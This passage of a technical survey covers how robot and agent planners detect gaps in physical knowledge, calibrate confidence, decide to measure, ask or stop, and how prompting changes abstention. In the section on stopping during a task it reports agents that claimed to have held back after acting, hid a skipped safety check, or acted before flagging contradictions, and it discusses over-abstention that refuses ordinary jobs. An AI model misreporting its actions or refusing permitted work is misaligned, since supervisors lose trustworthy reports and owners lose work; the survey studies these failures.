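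As the last row shows, token probabilities were close to chance in Gu and colleagues' comparison, even on seen tasks. Zollo and Zemel found them useful in some tests on familiar simulated tasks. The two studies combine the probabilities over a run differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but an owner shouldn't rely on this signal for an unfamiliar task without testing it.

SAFE's threshold also depends on the familiar tasks, because the researchers set it using successful runs on them. They then checked how often it flagged successful runs on held-out tasks. In three of five tests, the false alarm rate exceeded the level they had chosen.

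In one simulated test, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. It also often raised an alarm before a person watching the video would have stepped in. Part of that lead may come from the labels, because annotators waited a few seconds after a robot froze, or several attempts if it kept missing an object, before marking a failure. In the real-robot examples, alarms came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped out of its gripper.

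The detector may be learning to recognize a robot in trouble rather than one that lacks physical knowledge. In the simulated tests, many failures looked alike. One VLA's arm moved into strange positions, and another's froze or shook in place. It makes sense that these signs carry over between tasks. But a robot that grips a heavy carton too weakly may show no such sign until the carton slips. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real robot's failures were harder to detect because they were more varied.

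### Checking the outcome before moving

An alarm before the first movement would avoid late warnings. Yuan and colleagues' system, covered in the previous section, predicts the results of ten possible movements and requests help if none fits the instruction. It checks again at each phase of the task, such as before placing a cup it has just picked up.

Checking outcomes avoids a weakness of methods that look for disagreement between possible movements. A robot can pick up a cup by the handle or the rim, so its possible movements may differ widely even if all of them would work. In simulation, the outcome-checking robot needed a person for 5.8% of its steps, compared with 27% for a robot that asked for help whenever copies of its controller disagreed and 20% for a robot whose human supervisor stepped in at will.

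The results don't show how the system handles unfamiliar tasks, though, because the 40 test cases came from the same collection of tasks as the 80 calibration cases. The researchers also recalibrate whenever the robot has learned from a person's corrections, since learning changes which movements it proposes. If that change requires recalibration, a new object or gripper probably does too.

### Giving relevant solved tasks more weight

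If the owner knows how the mix of tasks has changed, weighted conformal prediction can correct the threshold. Each solved task $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is how common tasks of its kind are in the new setting, divided by how common they are in the calibration set. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is then the smallest score for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le \hat{q}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i + \lambda} \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

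where $s_i$ is the score of task $i$ (1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option), $\epsilon$ is the permitted error rate, and $\lambda$ stands for the new task, whose score nobody knows yet. If all the weights and $\lambda$ equal 1, this is the ordinary threshold from the previous section.

In the workshop, suppose 360 of the 400 solved tasks are familiar and 40 are unfamiliar. If the mix changes to half and half, each familiar task gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and each unfamiliar one a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The old threshold excludes the correct option in about 7 familiar and 32 unfamiliar tasks. These make up 9.8% of the solved tasks by number but 41% by weight, so the owner can see the problem without waiting for accidents. To meet the 15% target with $\lambda = 5$, the new threshold may exclude the correct option in at most 11 of the 40 unfamiliar tasks. More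 options then stay in the prediction sets, so the robot asks more questions.

The correction also makes the threshold less certain, because it now depends mainly on 40 tasks. A standard formula for the effective number of examples, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, gives 144 instead of 400.

Tasks don't come labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the weights from the wording of the tasks. They convert each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then train a classifier to tell old descriptions from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and new descriptions, a solved task to which it gives a 90% probability of being new gets a weight of $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The owner needs a batch of task descriptions from the new setting, but not their correct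 answers.

Ordinary weighted conformal prediction uses the new task's own weight as $\lambda$. If that task is very unlike the solved ones, its weight can be so large that every option stays in the set, and the robot always asks. Lin, Li and colleagues use the largest weight among the solved tasks instead. This gives smaller sets but weakens the guarantee. The miss rate can exceed its target by an amount that depends on how much the model's scores differ between the old and new tasks. The owner can't measure that difference without solved tasks from the new setting.

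The tests used multiple-choice text questions in 17 subjects, with one subject for calibration and another for testing, in all 272 combinations. For several of the 16 language models, the ordinary method missed its 90% target in more than half of the combinations. The weighted method did better for every model on the median combination, with modestly larger prediction sets. It helped most where the ordinary method had done worst.

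It is unclear how much of this applies to physical tasks. Weighting can only use tasks the owner has already solved, so if the calibration set contains no slender rods, no choice of weights will show that the planner gets them wrong. The method also relies on differences in wording, and the classifier would probably treat two requests that differ only in "100 mm" and "200 mm" as almost identical. The hardest case is a carton that looks the same as before but is now heavy. The descriptions and pictures haven't changed, so every weight stays at about 1 even though the correct grip is different.

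### Simulating the plan

The methods so far estimate whether the agent is likely to be wrong. An owner can also check the plan itself with a tool that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, such as a simulator.

*MillBill* does this for milling, in which a rotating tool cuts a part out of a block. A small open-weight language model, Qwen3.8-27B, chooses the operations, tools and cutting speeds. Ordinary software calculates the tool's path, simulates the cutting and compares the result with the design. It fixes some errors and reports the rest to the language model, which can revise the plan. The system makes up to three attempts and keeps the best.

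The researchers tested it on 100 parts and measured how much of each part's surface was within 0.1 mm of the design. They compared it with language models that wrote their own code for the geometry and the tool's path.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.5% |
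| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% | 39.0% |

Qwen's own programs did worse than leaving the block uncut, which would have scored 10.6%. The same model inside MillBill did best, but the second row shows that this was mostly due to the software. An owner could reasonably conclude that a planner doesn't need to be good at geometry if other software handles it.

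The comparison favours MillBill somewhat, because the simulator that guides its revisions also scores the results, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got no feedback on their programs. With only one attempt, MillBill still led with 95.6%. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra did slightly better, with 90.2% against MillBill's 89.3%.

A simulator includes only the physics its builders put in. MillBill's simulator assumes that the part stays in place and keeps its shape, and it leaves out clamps, vibration and tool wear. Six of the 100 parts were too long for a typical machine of this kind. The plans that Karvonen criticised failed because a clamp covered a face that needed machining and the slender part would bend or vibrate. A simulator like this one would miss both problems. The steel rod from the earlier examples bends by 0.34 mm, more than three times the tolerance in the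 test, but the simulator would still show a perfect cut.

This limits what an owner can learn about an unfamiliar task from a good score in simulation. If the simulator leaves out an effect that didn't matter for the old parts, its record on those parts doesn't show whether the effect matters now. The most direct way to find out is to make a few real cuts and measure them.

### Geometric checks and physical calculations

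Some checks are narrower and can be more rigorous. Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, proposes a way to prove that a cutting machine won't hit an obstacle. G-code is the language that controls such machines. The software divides the space around the machine into small cells and marks those that contain clamps or other obstacles. It then enlarges the tool by a safety margin and checks every cell the tool passes through. If the tool would enter a forbidden cell, the software gives the language model the line of code that caused this and the region to avoid, and the model tries again.

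The proof covers only overlap in space. The tool may avoid every obstacle and still cut too fast or push the part out of its clamp. Even the collision result depends on a physical estimate, because someone has to choose the margin. A margin of 0.5 mm is enough for a rod that bends by 0.34 mm, but if the rod's free length doubles, it bends by 2.7 mm and the margin is too small. The software also needs the correct clamp positions, so an out-of-date drawing would make the proof worthless.

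Forces and bending require a physical calculation. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturing system called MAKA that restricts a language model to choosing which calculations to run. Every number has to come from a tool, such as a program that simulates cutting forces. A separate agent, the critic, then checks whether the recommendation is physically plausible, stays within safety limits and includes the source of each number. If the recommendation fails, the critic sends it back or refers it to a person. A person also has to approve any recommendation that passes.

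The researchers applied MAKA to titanium rotor blades, using scans of 16 finished blades and simulations of the cutting forces and of how far the blade bends. Unlike MillBill, MAKA takes bending into account. It divides the error in a blade's shape into a part due to the machine's movements, a part that grows from blade to blade and probably reflects tool wear, and a systematic remainder that it attributes to bending.

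In a test of how reliably the system could run such calculations, its success rate was up to 87.5 percentage points higher than that of a single model with the same tools. In simulation, its corrections reduced the predicted error over most of the blade from about 0.25 mm to about 0.025 mm. The researchers present the simulation as a check before deployment, and they haven't shown that the corrections work on a real blade. The error attributed to flexing is whatever remains after the other causes are accounted for, so it could include the effect of something nobody thought to model.

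Moving the arithmetic to a tool prevents invented numbers, but the planner can still choose the wrong calculation or enter the wrong values. Brass is roughly half as stiff as steel, so a planner that enters steel's stiffness for a brass part will get about half the true bending. The result will look precise and have a complete record of how it was produced, so the critic or the person approving the plan should check the inputs as well as the answer.

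### Describing the robot's body

When the robot changes, the planner may still plan for the old gripper or camera. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a written profile of the robot that lists its cameras, coordinate systems and physical limits. The paper's system, Thea, gives the profile to the language model at every step. To move Thea to a different robot, the owner replaces the profile and the tools that control the robot's movements. The researchers did this for three robots.

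A profile can prevent mistakes such as asking a robot with only a camera and a gripper to judge a smell. But giving the model the profile may not be enough. Yeke and colleagues' prompts listed the robot's abilities, and even the best model failed to abstain on most instructions that exceeded them. It would be safer for ordinary software to compare each planned action with the profile and block any that need a missing sensor or exceed a limit.

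Such software would need facts about the object as well as the robot. A five-kilogram load limit doesn't help if nobody knows what the carton weighs. The profile also has to stay accurate. If the rubber on the gripper wears smooth, the robot may drop objects well within its listed limits.

Thea also checks the result of every action that handles an object. The language model can't skip this check, and it doesn't see the condition that the action has to meet, so it can't simply declare that the condition holds. If the check fails, the system looks for the cause and tries again. Wang and colleagues calculate how much this could help. If a step succeeds with probability $p$, the check is right with probability $\alpha$, and the robot has up to $k$ attempts, the chance of a real success that passes the check is

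$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1 - r^k}{1 - r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha,$$

where $r$ is the chance that the check calls for another attempt. A task with ten steps that each succeed 85% of the time works in only 20% of cases without checks. With five attempts per step and a check that is right 90% of the time, this rises to 82%. A check that is no better than a coin toss makes things slightly worse than no check at all.

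The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. That is reasonable for a gripper that sometimes misses, but not for a robot that lacks a physical fact. A robot that always grips a heavy carton too weakly will drop it on all five attempts. Each extra attempt also gives the check another chance to accept a failure by mistake. If the check is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of these failures rises from 10% with one attempt to 41% with five ($1 - 0.9^5$).

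Thea diagnoses the cause to prevent such repetition, and this can work if the system identifies the weight as the problem. Diagnosis doesn't help if the first attempt does permanent damage, such as a cut that is too deep.

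## Choosing whether to answer, measure, ask or stop

An agent that notices a gap in its physical knowledge has to decide whether to act anyway, take a measurement, ask someone or stop. Sometimes the missing fact doesn't matter. If a shelf can hold 50 kg and no carton in the warehouse weighs more than 20 kg, a robot can put a sealed carton on the shelf without weighing it, although it may still need the weight to choose its grip.

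A measurement is worth taking only if at least one possible result would change what the agent does. The expected improvement, which decision theorists call the value of information, also has to exceed the cost of measuring. As in the section on scoring, let a success be worth 1, let a failure cost $c$, and let abstaining be worth 0. If the agent's best plan works with probability $p$, and a measurement would always show it a plan that works, the measurement is worth

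$$1 - \max\big(0,\ p - (1-p)\,c\big).$$

When an agent is 95% confident ($p = 0.95$) and the penalty for failure is 9 ($c = 9$), acting without measuring is worth 0.5, so the measurement is also worth 0.5. If the penalty is only 1, acting is worth 0.9 and the measurement only 0.1. An agent should therefore measure more readily when the penalty is larger, even if it is just as confident. The gains from measuring also add up when several decisions depend on the same fact.

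*Value of Information* (2026) gives language model agents a procedure for deciding whether to ask a question. The agent writes a few possible questions and likely replies to each. For each question, it estimates how good its best action would be after each reply, averages these estimates, and subtracts the value of its best action now and a penalty for asking. If the highest result is positive, the agent asks that question and repeats the process, up to a fixed number of questions.

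This calculation relies on the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a planner is 99.9% sure that a tailstock will work on a thin brass part. With $c = 9$, it will value a machinist's advice at only 0.01 points and won't ask. If the tailstock actually works one time in ten, the planner loses 8 points on average by acting on that belief.

### Choosing an experiment

Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *New Evidence, Same Choice*, tested whether VLMs can tell when they need another measurement. In one of their three kinds of problem, a block of mass $m$ gets a push with a known impulse $J$ and slides a distance

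$$d = \frac{J^2}{2\mu g m^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. The model has to say whether the block will pass a mark. Suppose $J$ is 2 newton-seconds and the block weighs either 1 or 1.25 kg.

| Friction | Distance if 1 kg | Distance if 1.25 kg | Mark at 0.42 m | Mark at 0.84 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 m | 0.65 m | Passes either way, so answer | Measure the mass |
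| 0.4 | 0.51 m | 0.33 m | Measure the mass | Falls short either way, so answer |

The agent is equally ignorant of the mass in all four cases, but the mass matters in only two of them.

Saha and colleagues gave each model a picture of an earlier experiment that revealed one of two unknown properties. For example, it might show how far the block coasted from a known speed, which reveals the friction but not the mass. The model could then stop and answer, measure either property for one unit, or measure both for two. It could also use one unit on a free-fall test that revealed neither. The other problems involved bouncing objects and masses on springs.

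The study used 144 sets of physical parameters, which gave 576 decisions. The researchers grouped these into 288 pairs in which the two decisions differed only in the picture, then regrouped them into 288 pairs in which they differed only in the threshold, such as the position of the mark. In every pair, it is right to stop in one case and measure in the other. Always stopping would therefore be right half the time but would never get both decisions in a pair right. The table shows the results for the pairs with different pictures.

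| Model | Same choice twice: direct reply | Both right: direct reply | Same choice twice: brief reasoning | Both right: brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 96.9% | 0.3% | 88.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 98.3% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 98.3% | 0.3% | 79.9% | 2.1% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 95.1% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 0.0% |
| Idefics3 8B | 97.6% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% |
| Pixtral 12B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 0.3% |

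In direct replies, the models tended to repeat one choice, which differed between models. Pixtral stopped in 97.6% of cases, while Qwen 3B nearly always bought a test. When Qwen 3B bought a single measurement on a problem that needed one, it chose the property already shown in the picture 83.5% of the time. Brief reasoning made the models' choices more varied but not always more accurate. The share of correct decisions fell from 49.5% to 21.0% for Qwen 32B and from 48.8% to 17.2% for Pixtral.

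Choosing a useful measurement also didn't mean that a model could use the result. When the researchers supplied the result of a test that settled the question, Qwen 3B, the best model when replying directly, answered correctly only 34.6% of the time. Four of the others replied "undetermined" almost every time.

The main limitation is that the models were also bad at the physics. The researchers had planned to require 75% accuracy from Qwen 7B when the prompt supplied every property as a number. It scored 49.6%, and no other model reached 75%. A model that can't calculate how far the block will slide can't work out whether the mass matters, so the results can't distinguish poor choice of experiments from weak physics. The 16-token limit on direct replies made the problem worse. Pixtral often began a derivation and ran out of tokens, and only one of its 1,152 replies to these questions counted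 as an answer. All six models are also small or old by current standards.

### Running the experiment with a robot arm

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and separated the physics from the other skills. Its simulated laboratory has 35 experiments, such as finding the concentration of an acid or measuring gravity with a pendulum. The agent gets a goal but no procedure. It has to choose the measurements, operate the equipment with a robot arm, read the instruments through cameras and decide when it has enough readings. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7%.

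To find out what held the agents back, the researchers supplied the instrument readings as text on 27 tasks. The three agents they tested calculated the right answer in 96 to 100% of cases, so they evidently knew the physics that the models in the sliding-block study lacked. The table shows the success rates on five tasks when the agents had to read the instruments themselves.

| What the agent has to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
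|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the method, operate the arm, read | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate the arm and read, with the method supplied | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Read only, with the method supplied | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The agents were fairly good at choosing measurements for textbook experiments, and the arm was their main obstacle. Giving them the method lowered their scores. Gao and colleagues found that the agents followed the written steps without adapting to what was happening. For example, they read a pointer before the tray had stopped moving.

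The agents did worse when they had to decide how much to find out. Five of the 35 tasks ask for the best result the equipment allows, such as a bridge that carries the most weight, and in 80% of these runs the agent measured at most one design. In 66% of the runs the agent never measured any design of its own, often because it had failed to seat a block or mount a lens, so poor judgement is only part of the explanation. But agents also gave up early. Of the unsuccessful runs that the agent itself ended, 51% left more than a third of the budget unused.

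Most of these tasks tell the agent which quantity to find. A planner that has to move a carton isn't told to find its weight, so a good score on these tasks doesn't show that an agent would notice it needs the weight.

### Whom to ask

A person can usually say what they want but may not know the physical fact the agent needs, so the right source depends on what information the agent is missing.

| What the agent doesn't know | Good source | Poor source |
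|---|---|---|
| Which bowl the user means | The user | A material data sheet |
| What a sealed carton weighs | A scale, or whoever packed it | Someone who can only see the outside |
| How much a shelf can hold | The manufacturer's rating | The person who wants the carton put away |
| Whether thin brass will bow under a tailstock | An experienced machinist, or a trial on scrap | The customer who ordered the part |

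A robot's own sensors are sometimes the best source of information. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that dropped objects for known reasons: a weak grip, a heavy object or low friction. A classifier that used force and gripper readings identified the cause 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best image classifier. The simulator accounts for part of this gap because its images don't show weight or friction. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a bystander could tell the robot why it dropped something.

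After a failure, the robot can attempt a repair based on its own diagnosis, or ask a person and then attempt one. In the study, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The simulated person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the expected costs are

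$$\text{act: } 11 - 10p, \qquad \text{ask: } 6 - 1.5p.$$

The robot should therefore ask when $p$ is below 59%. If the penalty for asking is 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

The robot can also consult its force data at a cost of 0.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, correctly diagnosed 31% of dropped objects from images alone and 51% when it also received the force data as ten lines of text. These accuracies give the following expected costs.

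| Cost of a question | Act on the images | Read the force data, then act | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

If Qwen could use the force data as well as the classifier does, its expected cost would fall to about 1.6. For this kind of failure, the owner would gain more by improving how the robot reads its sensors than by refining how it decides when to ask.

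None of the six open-weight models weighed the penalties sensibly. Qwen asked every time, even when the penalty for a question was 10. Llama-3.2-11B asked only 19 to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was 1. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify correct diagnoses, so Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on each model's measured accuracy. This partly protects against confident errors, because a model that often makes them about dropped objects will have a low measured accuracy for that type of failure. But that accuracy is an average, so it can't show which particular diagnosis is wrong.

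Four of the models reached 70 to 81% accuracy after asking, mostly because the researchers made the simulated person 80% reliable. Suppose a real bystander names the right cause 40% of the time, a wrong one 30% of the time, and otherwise doesn't know. The expected loss from asking is then $10 - 3p$, and the threshold for $p$, the robot's own chance of being right, below which it should ask drops from 59% to 14%. A robot that guesses at random among three causes is right 33% of the time, so it shouldn't ask this person.

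Accuracy also depends on how the person words the reply. When the simulated person paraphrased the listed options ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers") or described what a bystander would have seen, Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. Two of the four models lost little accuracy. Before acting, a robot could reduce such misunderstandings by stating the cause it has inferred and asking the person to confirm it.

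### The cost of asking too often

A robot that asks as often as KnowNo's food-sorting arm takes up a lot of its owner's time. Frequent questions may also lead people to reply without thinking, which makes the answers less reliable.

One way to limit questions is to penalize repeated interruptions. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty for interrupting is highest just after the robot asks a question, then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot therefore needs to expect more information from a second question if it asks soon after the first than if it waits.

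An agent should also look for an answer before it interrupts anyone. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated in-car assistant. If a driver asks for a route to Paris and the car's stored preferences show that the driver always wants the fastest one, the assistant fails the task if it asks which route to take. Similarly, a warehouse robot shouldn't ask for a weight that is printed on the carton.

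Refusing also has a downside. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) lets a robot's operator set a penalty for each combination of response and type of instruction. In the main example, the penalty is 1 for asking about a clear instruction, 4 for refusing one, and 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, since a person who insists might talk the robot into it. With these penalties, if an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only if it is at least 95% sure that the instruction is clear. It should refuse if it is less than 40% sure, and ask in between. If the instruction is instead either clear or impossible, with penalties of 3 for trying to carry out an impossible instruction and 1 for asking about it, the thresholds fall to 67% and 25%.

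Derner estimates these probabilities from ten sampled answers and the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. With three small language models, the average penalty per household instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the three simpler methods, and the system executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. In two new robot domains, its advantage was statistically significant in only 9 of 18 comparisons. Each decision requires eleven model replies. The tests covered decisions about written instructions rather than movements. The system can gather information only by asking, so a version for physical work would also need the option to measure.

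Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses. An owner could therefore raise the penalty for refusing, but should leave the penalty for a dangerous action unchanged, because people may lose that preference once an attempt breaks something.

### Stopping during a task

Some gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when this happens, using simulated software tools for jobs such as booking travel and managing files. The benchmark has 263 matched pairs of tasks. The agent can complete one task in each pair, while the other contains a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a failed tool. An agent gets a pair right only if it completes the first task and refuses or asks for clarification in the second.

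Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% and GPT-5.5 got 52.5%. On average, the models passed 81% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59% of those they should have stopped. They were no more likely to stop when a mistake would change something than when they only had to write a report.

In 97 pairs, the reason to stop appears only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these pairs, the agent had already received a tool result that revealed the problem but went ahead anyway. More measurements wouldn't have helped in those cases. A robot would make the same mistake if it measured a load above its limit and kept lifting.

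Seven models pointed out that the instructions for rebooking a flight were contradictory only after they had cancelled it. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took an action or delivered a result it should have withheld, then claimed to have held back. A supervisor should therefore check the record of what the agent did as well as the agent's own account. In another 17.8% of these runs, the agent held back without saying that anything was wrong, so a supervisor would have to guess why.

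How soon an agent stops also matters, because each extra step can waste time or material. According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues, *Agentic Abstention* (Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures this by adapting existing tests of web shopping, computer use and question answering. Some tasks become impossible because of the instruction, and others because of the environment, for example when the item to buy is missing.

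CAR-bench shows how inconsistent agents can be. Its 240 tasks include 90 in which the researchers removed a tool, a setting or data that the assistant needs, and 50 with an ambiguous request. They ran each task three times.

| GPT-5 with reasoning | Right at least once in three runs | Right in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 82% | 60% |
| Ambiguous request | 68% | 36% |

A tester who runs each case once could easily mistake an agent that sometimes knows when to stop for one that always does. Kirmayr and colleagues analysed GPT-5's failures in tests where a language model plays the driver. About 90% of the failures they analysed on ambiguous requests involved acting too early. When something was missing, GPT-5 often hid that it had skipped a required check, such as looking up the weather before opening the sunroof. Mistakes by the model playing the driver affected about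 6% of the GPT-5 runs with something missing.

Newer models do somewhat better. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was right in all three runs on 60% of tasks, averaged over the three types, compared with 54% for GPT-5. Written guidance based on earlier attempts raised this to 94.5%, but the researchers had developed the guidance on the same tasks. On a hidden set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with such guidance scored 70%.

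All three benchmarks test digital or simulated tool use, and none depends on weight, friction or strength, so their scores can't predict how often a robot will stop when it should. But the order in which an agent works matters for robots too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues divide tools into those that look something up, those that check a condition and those that change something. A robot's owner could label its actions the same way and have ordinary software block an irreversible action until the robot has passed the necessary checks.

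Stopping is also harder for a robot than for a software agent, which can usually halt between two tool calls without making things worse. A robot holding a carton above someone's head has to put it down first, so a robot's plan should include a safe place to stop at each stage.

### When measuring is dangerous

Unlike looking up a record, taking a physical measurement can damage the object. A robot that squeezes an egg to test its strength may break it. In Gao and colleagues' laboratory, some trials use up material, so an agent that experiments carelessly may have too little left for the final attempt.

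The expected loss from a measurement should therefore include the damage it might do. In the example at the start of this section, with $p = 0.95$ and $c = 9$, the measurement was worth 0.5. Suppose that a test lift takes time worth 0.1 and that dropping the carton loses 9. If the chance of a drop is 1%, the expected loss from the test is $0.1 + 0.01 \times 9 = 0.19$, so the test is worth doing, but at 5% the expected loss rises to 0.55, which is more than the measurement is worth.

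The agent may need the missing fact to estimate this risk. For example, a robot that doesn't know a carton's weight can't be sure that a test lift is safe. It can choose a test that would be safe for any plausible weight, such as raising the carton by a centimetre with a strict limit on the force. If even the mildest test could hurt someone or destroy something valuable, the robot should ask or stop.

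A safe test can also expose an agent's confident but false belief. Suppose the lathe planner that treats bending as proportional to length makes a light trial cut, with a force of 20 newtons, on a rod that sticks out 200 mm. It would predict a bend of 0.14 mm and measure 0.54 mm. The trial is safe because it would leave the rod too thick, which another cut can correct. But the planner's high confidence in its prediction would lead it to rate a trial as having little value, so the owner should require one before any irreversible cut, however confident the planner is.

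## Prompting and training agents to admit gaps

Requiring a trial cut works around a planner's misplaced confidence without changing the planner. An owner can also try to change the agent through its instructions or further training. Either can make the agent abstain far more often, but not always on the tasks for which it lacks knowledge.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

The easiest change is to add one sentence to the prompt. Pramono and colleagues repeated their TRAPSBench tests with an added instruction to respond "I don't know" rather than guess if the evidence was insufficient for a definite answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall rose from 30% to 83%, while its accuracy stayed at 72%. Its PECS, which combines accuracy with the two abstention rates, rose from 0.199 to 0.564. One sentence can't have taught the model how to spot a hidden collision, so it could probably spot many of these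 gaps already.

Permission to admit gaps doesn't work for every model. On the chaotic videos, it raised the PECS of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only from 0.008 to 0.034. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The small Gemma 4 E4B's recall rose from 43% to 76%, but its false abstention also rose, from 2.8% to 25.6%. Its PECS still went up, from 0.160 to 0.215. Abstaining more often can raise PECS by itself, so the higher score doesn't show that Gemma got better at recognising unanswerable questions.

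To separate the two, suppose that an agent has some degree of doubt about each item and abstains when the doubt passes a threshold. A prompt may lower the threshold, which raises both abstention rates. Or it may move the doubt about unanswerable items further from the doubt about answerable ones, which is what the owner wants. If both follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

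$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{abstention recall}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false abstention}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). If only the threshold moves, $d'$ stays the same.

The table applies this to three models from TRAPSBench and to two agents that Wu and colleagues prompted to abstain on AbstainEQA. The two agents are the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HM-EQA, which explores a simulated home before it answers. Their false abstention rates follow from the published precision, since half of the questions were answerable.

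| Agent | Recall | False abstention | Difference (points) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 29 → 79 | 1.6 → 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 17 → 62 | 1.5 → 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 40 → 50 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29% → 76% | 9% → 58% | 20 → 18 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| HM-EQA | 27% → 99% | 21% → 100% | 7 → −1 | 0.2 → none |

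The two large models got better at telling items that called for abstention from those that did not, while Gemma and Qwen mostly became more reluctant to answer. With the more detailed of two prompts, HM-EQA abstained on 183 of 184 unanswerable questions but also on all 184 answerable ones, so its near-perfect recall does not show that it can tell them apart. The values of $d'$ are rough because they depend heavily on small false abstention rates and the real distributions may not be normal.

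PECS counts Gemma's new abstentions on answerable items as mistakes, but a robot's owner might welcome them, because most seem to have replaced wrong answers. Abstentions on these items rose by 23 points, while accuracy fell by only one, from 47% to 46%. Accuracy would have fallen by about 11 points if Gemma had withheld right and wrong answers at the same rate. Among the answers it did give, the share that were correct rose from about 48% to 62%. The effect may be smaller, because the judges could also credit a correct answer mentioned in a reply that ended in abstention.

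Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite. Permission to abstain made it much better at abstaining when evidence was missing, but only slightly reduced its wrong answers when the evidence was there, from 26.5% of answerable items to about 24%.

Even a low false abstention rate can be a nuisance if most tasks are answerable. If 50 of 1,000 tasks lacked the necessary evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro would abstain correctly on about 42 tasks and wrongly on about 40. Gemma would abstain correctly on 38 and wrongly on 243.

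### A written policy for robots

Besides permitting two planners to abstain, Yeke and colleagues gave them a written policy on when to do so, a set of worked examples, or both. They tested each version on 1,000 of the instructions in RoboAbstention.

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
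| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The policy describes all eight categories in the test, and the examples include one from each category and one ordinary task. In one example, the robot refuses to put a chair inside a mug, and all the physically impossible instructions in the test also involve objects too big for a container. The results show that the planners can apply a checklist to the kinds of case it describes, but not that they would notice a gap nobody had listed, such as a shelf too weak for a carton. Gemini's 100% on physically impossible instructions is also based on only about eight items, if the 1,000 test items have the same mix of categories as the full benchmark.

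All 1,000 instructions call for abstention, and neither the main results nor the appendix includes a false abstention rate. Gemini's recall rose by 75 points, so the difference between its recall and its false abstention rate improved unless false abstention rose by more than that. HM-EQA's false abstention rate rose by 79 points, so such a rise is possible, although it seems unlikely for a stronger model. But a much smaller rise would make the robot impractical. At 40% false abstention, it would refuse two out of every five ordinary jobs without lowering the published score.

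### Training on ready-made examples

A model can learn the wrong thing from training even when its false abstention rate stays low. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain on AbstainEQA questions, then checked whether the result depended on what the robot had seen.

| Version | Recall | False abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27% | 8% |
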